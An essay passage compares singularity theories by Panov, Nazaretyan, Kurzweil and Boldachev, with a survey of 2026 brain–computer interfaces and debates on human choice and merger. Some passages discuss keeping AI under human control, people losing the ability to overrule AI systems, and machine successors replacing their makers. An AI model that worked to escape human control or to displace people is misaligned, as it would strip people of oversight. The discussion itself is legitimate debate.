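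Altman has since become more cautious. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, in a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", which implies that it hasn't started. He also wants governments to limit how far AI can improve itself and how intelligent it may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and control it. Kurzweil would instead close the gap between people and AI by making people more intelligent.

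### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

The technology for doing that is much less advanced than AI. Existing brain–computer interfaces are medical devices that partly restore a lost ability. In March 2026 China approved the first invasive one for commercial use, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*. The device, NEO, helps people with spinal cord injuries in the neck regain some hand movement. Surgeons place its eight sensors on the membrane around the brain (The Next Web, 2026). The hospitals that tested it had treated 32 patients, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026).

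Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, goes deeper, using a robot to sew fine electrode threads into the motor cortex. Software turns the signals for intended movements into commands for a computer. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received the implant in January 2024 so that he could move a cursor by thought. More than 30 people have since taken part in the company's studies. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the American regulator had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell the implant. The regulator has not approved the implant itself.

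The most impressive results are in speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The implant decoded his attempted speech at an average of 56 words a minute, and he judged 92 per cent of the sentences at least mostly correct. He communicated almost two million words with it and kept a full-time job. Other implants have reached 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

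These devices help patients greatly but do not yet take them beyond ordinary human ability. Even a perfect speech implant would only let someone communicate as fast as a healthy person talks. None of the devices adds memory or reasoning, and all of them need the surgery that Kurzweil hoped to avoid. Nanobots that could do what he describes do not exist, and his original date for them is about four years away.

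The delay weakens the main argument for merger. According to Penguin's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Even if every date is right, machines could be far more intelligent than people for ten years or more before most people merge with them, and people would have to keep those machines safe with the brains they already have. The period will be longer if the AI is on time and the interfaces are late, as now seems likely.

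## Where Boldachev agrees and disagrees with the others

There is no confirmed statement by Boldachev about Panov, Nazaretyan or Kurzweil, or about transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to free people from their biological limits. There is also no confirmed reply to him from any of the three. The three disagree among themselves on four questions that any account of the singularity has to answer, but Boldachev doesn't answer any of the four in a confirmed text.

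Boldachev's 2025 paper on event records doesn't imply that Panov is wrong to date events such as the Cambrian explosion. Panov's formula needs a date for every event and the paper's scheme needs no shared clock, but the scheme is designed for recording the steps of a workflow.

The answers of the other three are roughly these:

| | Panov | Nazaretyan | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do shorter intervals show that a process is ending? | Yes, but not what follows | Yes, in a transition comparable to the origin of life | No, growth stays finite and continues |
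| What ends? | The series of ever faster transitions | The history of "biological" humanity | The superiority of unaided human minds |
| Does the outcome depend on choice? | It depends first on whether strong AI is possible | Yes, through cultural restraint | Hardly, since the singularity is inevitable |
| Can people merge with machines? | Yes, if strong AI is impossible | Perhaps, through symbiosis | Yes |

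### Do shorter intervals show that a process is ending?

Kurzweil can answer no because his curve has no limit date. Panov's progression has a limit date, so it had to break off, but it could have broken off early and without anything important ending.

Panov's list of transitions ends in 1991. If Korotayev's equation for the list still held, the next transitions would have come in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2025, with several more in 2026. Matches for the early dates are easy to find, because anyone who looks for an event near a given date will find one. Deep learning took off in 2012, COVID-19 spread in 2020, and chatbots reached a mass public from late 2022. But the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people and isn't on Panov's list, so a far less deadly pandemic hardly belongs there.

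In a fair test, researchers would set the criteria first and then ask people who don't know the formula to pick the transitions. Even then, getting a result would take a long time. Korotayev expects change to slow down, and if he is right, the next transition could be many decades away. One long gap wouldn't prove much, because the intervals on the existing list are already very uneven.

His expectation also depends on whether people or machines do the inventing. The feedback between population and invention weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it if machines can do research, because the income from their discoveries could pay for more machines, and the number of researchers would no longer depend on birth rates. Spending on computers would then rise with knowledge, and Kurzweil's own model becomes hyperbolic under that condition.

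This is the best reason to think that the acceleration could resume, and Panov's list has no bearing on it. The argument would fail if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than the number of machines, or if research had to wait for slow experiments and new factories. Measuring how many more discoveries each doubling of AI research effort produces would give better evidence than another list of turning points, and it would take years instead of centuries.

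### What would end?

The three authors could all be right about what ends, because they are talking about different things. People could lose their intellectual lead while governments and markets carried on much as before. Chess is a small example, since computers have beaten the world's best players since the late 1990s and people still play in enormous numbers. Civilisation could also collapse, for example in a large nuclear war, without any machine being cleverer than its makers.

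*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) sorts singularity hypotheses into two scenarios. In one, machines reach human-level intelligence and then surpass it within about four decades, and may become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people raise their own intelligence and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The paper treats the two as opposites and attributes much of the confusion in the debate to the use of "singularity" for both.

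The distinction between the two routes is useful, but the paper ties each route too closely to an outcome. A superintelligent machine might cure diseases, and an enhanced minority might rule everyone else. Kurzweil also expects both routes, with machines surpassing people first and people then catching up by merging with them.

Nazaretyan's simple attractor, the path to breakdown, fits neither scenario because it requires no superhuman mind. The apparent subject of Boldachev's 2008 book might not fit either, since political and economic institutions can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. But Boldachev does not necessarily side with Nazaretyan. He could just as well hold that machines bring the institutions down, or that better ones replace them.

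The order of events would help decide between Nazaretyan and Kurzweil. If machines surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work and violence remained rare for decades afterwards, Nazaretyan's restraints would have held, but his claim that this century brings a crisis on the scale of the origin of life would look exaggerated. If a major war or ecological collapse came first, Kurzweil's computing curve might have measured the wrong thing. In late 2026, it is too early to tell. Machines already do much intellectual work better than most people, but people still run the institutions.

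Whether humans lead evolution is harder to measure than intelligence or stability. People at one company could use AI for every calculation and still choose the company's aims. Another company could have human directors who approve whatever the AI recommends because they can no longer judge it. The two would look the same from the outside until the directors tried to refuse something. A useful record would show how often people overrule their AI systems and whether the decision takes effect.

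### How much depends on human choice?

Nazaretyan gives human psychology the largest role. In *Mental dimension in social causalities*, he argues that political analysts exaggerate economic and resource factors and therefore make bad forecasts. He holds that in most historical cases, mass moods and the ambitions and talents of leaders shape events more than outside conditions do.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the great crises came as if on schedule. If moods and leaders decide most events, the human part of the series ought to be irregular. He could answer that people determine how a crisis ends but not when it comes. The history of technology gives this answer some support. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day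 in 1876, so the telephone would probably have been invented even without one of them.

Individuals may matter very little to whether a powerful technology appears but a great deal to whether it kills people. By the usual account, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked him out of it. Someone else in Arkhipov's place might have agreed to fire. This comes close to supporting Nazaretyan's view, but it doesn't show that moods outweigh resources in *most* cases. Showing that would require comparing many societies that faced similar shortages and threats under different leaders.

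Kurzweil gives human choice a much smaller role. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he presents the law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and says people underestimate what is coming because they expect change to continue at its current pace.

His position is stronger than it sounds, because even a drastic restriction on computing might not delay progress for long. At the pace his formula gives for 2025, computing power per dollar doubles in less than a year, so a policy that took away nine-tenths of the available computing would delay progress by only about three years. Growth in computing power per dollar would not overcome a permanent ceiling, though, since people would not be allowed to use the extra power. Such a ceiling might even be enforceable, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips.

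People have stopped a steep technological trend before. The most powerful nuclear explosive grew from about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima in 1945 to about 50 megatons in a Soviet test in 1961, doubling roughly every 17 months. At that rate, the largest bomb of 1981 would have yielded about a million megatons. But no one has tested a bomb larger than the 1961 device, though the physics had not changed. More accurate missiles made huge bombs unnecessary, and in 1963 the main nuclear powers of the time, except France, agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

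This example shows that steepness alone doesn't make a curve inevitable. It is less encouraging about AI, because the governments lost almost nothing by giving up larger bombs. A country or company that held back a more capable AI might lose a great deal, at least if its rivals didn't hold back too. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev allow humanity 15 to 20 years after human-level AI to choose its path, but a few governments and companies make the decisions. The best evidence of a real choice would be a limit that they kept to even though they lost something by it.

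In his later notes, Panov treats whether strong AI is possible as a fact about nature that comes before any choice. But even if strong AI is possible, humanity might not degrade, because people could decide not to build it, or could build it so that it kept serving their aims. Panov would need to show that neither is feasible.

### Merger, or evolution without humans

In his 2018 slides, Panov distinguishes artificial intelligence, which he defines as an autonomous device capable of intellectual activity, from "instrumental intelligence", which is human intelligence using tools such as calculators, databases, books, or pencil and paper. This distinction is useful for thinking about merger. If instrumental intelligence includes writing, people have been joining their minds to tools since they learned to write, and Kurzweil's brain interface would begin as a much faster tool of the same kind.

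A partnership between people and machines might not last. In 2005 two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters were also allowed to use computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and when. For some years a person and a program together played better than either alone, but today a person adds next to nothing to a top chess program.

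If the same happens in other kinds of work, merger faces a problem that better electrodes wouldn't solve. A person connected to a superintelligent system would slow it down, and anyone who cared only about performance would leave the person out. This supports Panov's view that symbiosis is secure only if strong AI proves impossible. It also means that AI's progress since 2018 has made merger less likely on Panov's assumptions, though on Kurzweil's it has brought merger closer.

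Kurzweil's best reply is that people will merge with machines to live longer and to understand and enjoy more, not to be efficient, and that most of what people value would fail a test of efficiency. This reply works as long as people, or machines that care about them, control the resources. It would fail if competing systems had to drop everything they didn't need to survive. The main disagreement is about how fierce the competition will be, which brain scanning can't settle. Nazaretyan's hope for a symbiosis without the brain's need for fear and anger also depends on how fierce it is, because minds still willing to fight would have an advantage over rivals that weren't.

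The dispute is also partly about the word "human". Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to do nearly all of its thinking. An opponent could describe the same future as evolution continuing in something that isn't human, and no experiment would show which of them was using the word correctly. It would still be unclear whether the person survives and whether the person's aims guide the enlarged mind. Someone could test whether their aims still guide it in stages, by adding a small amount of artificial capacity, disconnecting it after a year, and asking whether they still endorsed what they had done while connected. That test would stop working once the artificial part did most of the thinking, because the person might not understand the decisions after disconnecting.

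In the slides, Panov says the talk is motivated partly by the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and its connection with models of the future. Other civilisations would be the most direct evidence on this question, since some of them would already have gone through the change. If machine successors usually replaced their makers and then spread between the stars, astronomers might see signs of them. They have found none so far, but they could also find none if technological civilisations were extremely rare, usually destroyed themselves, or merged with their machines and stayed at home.
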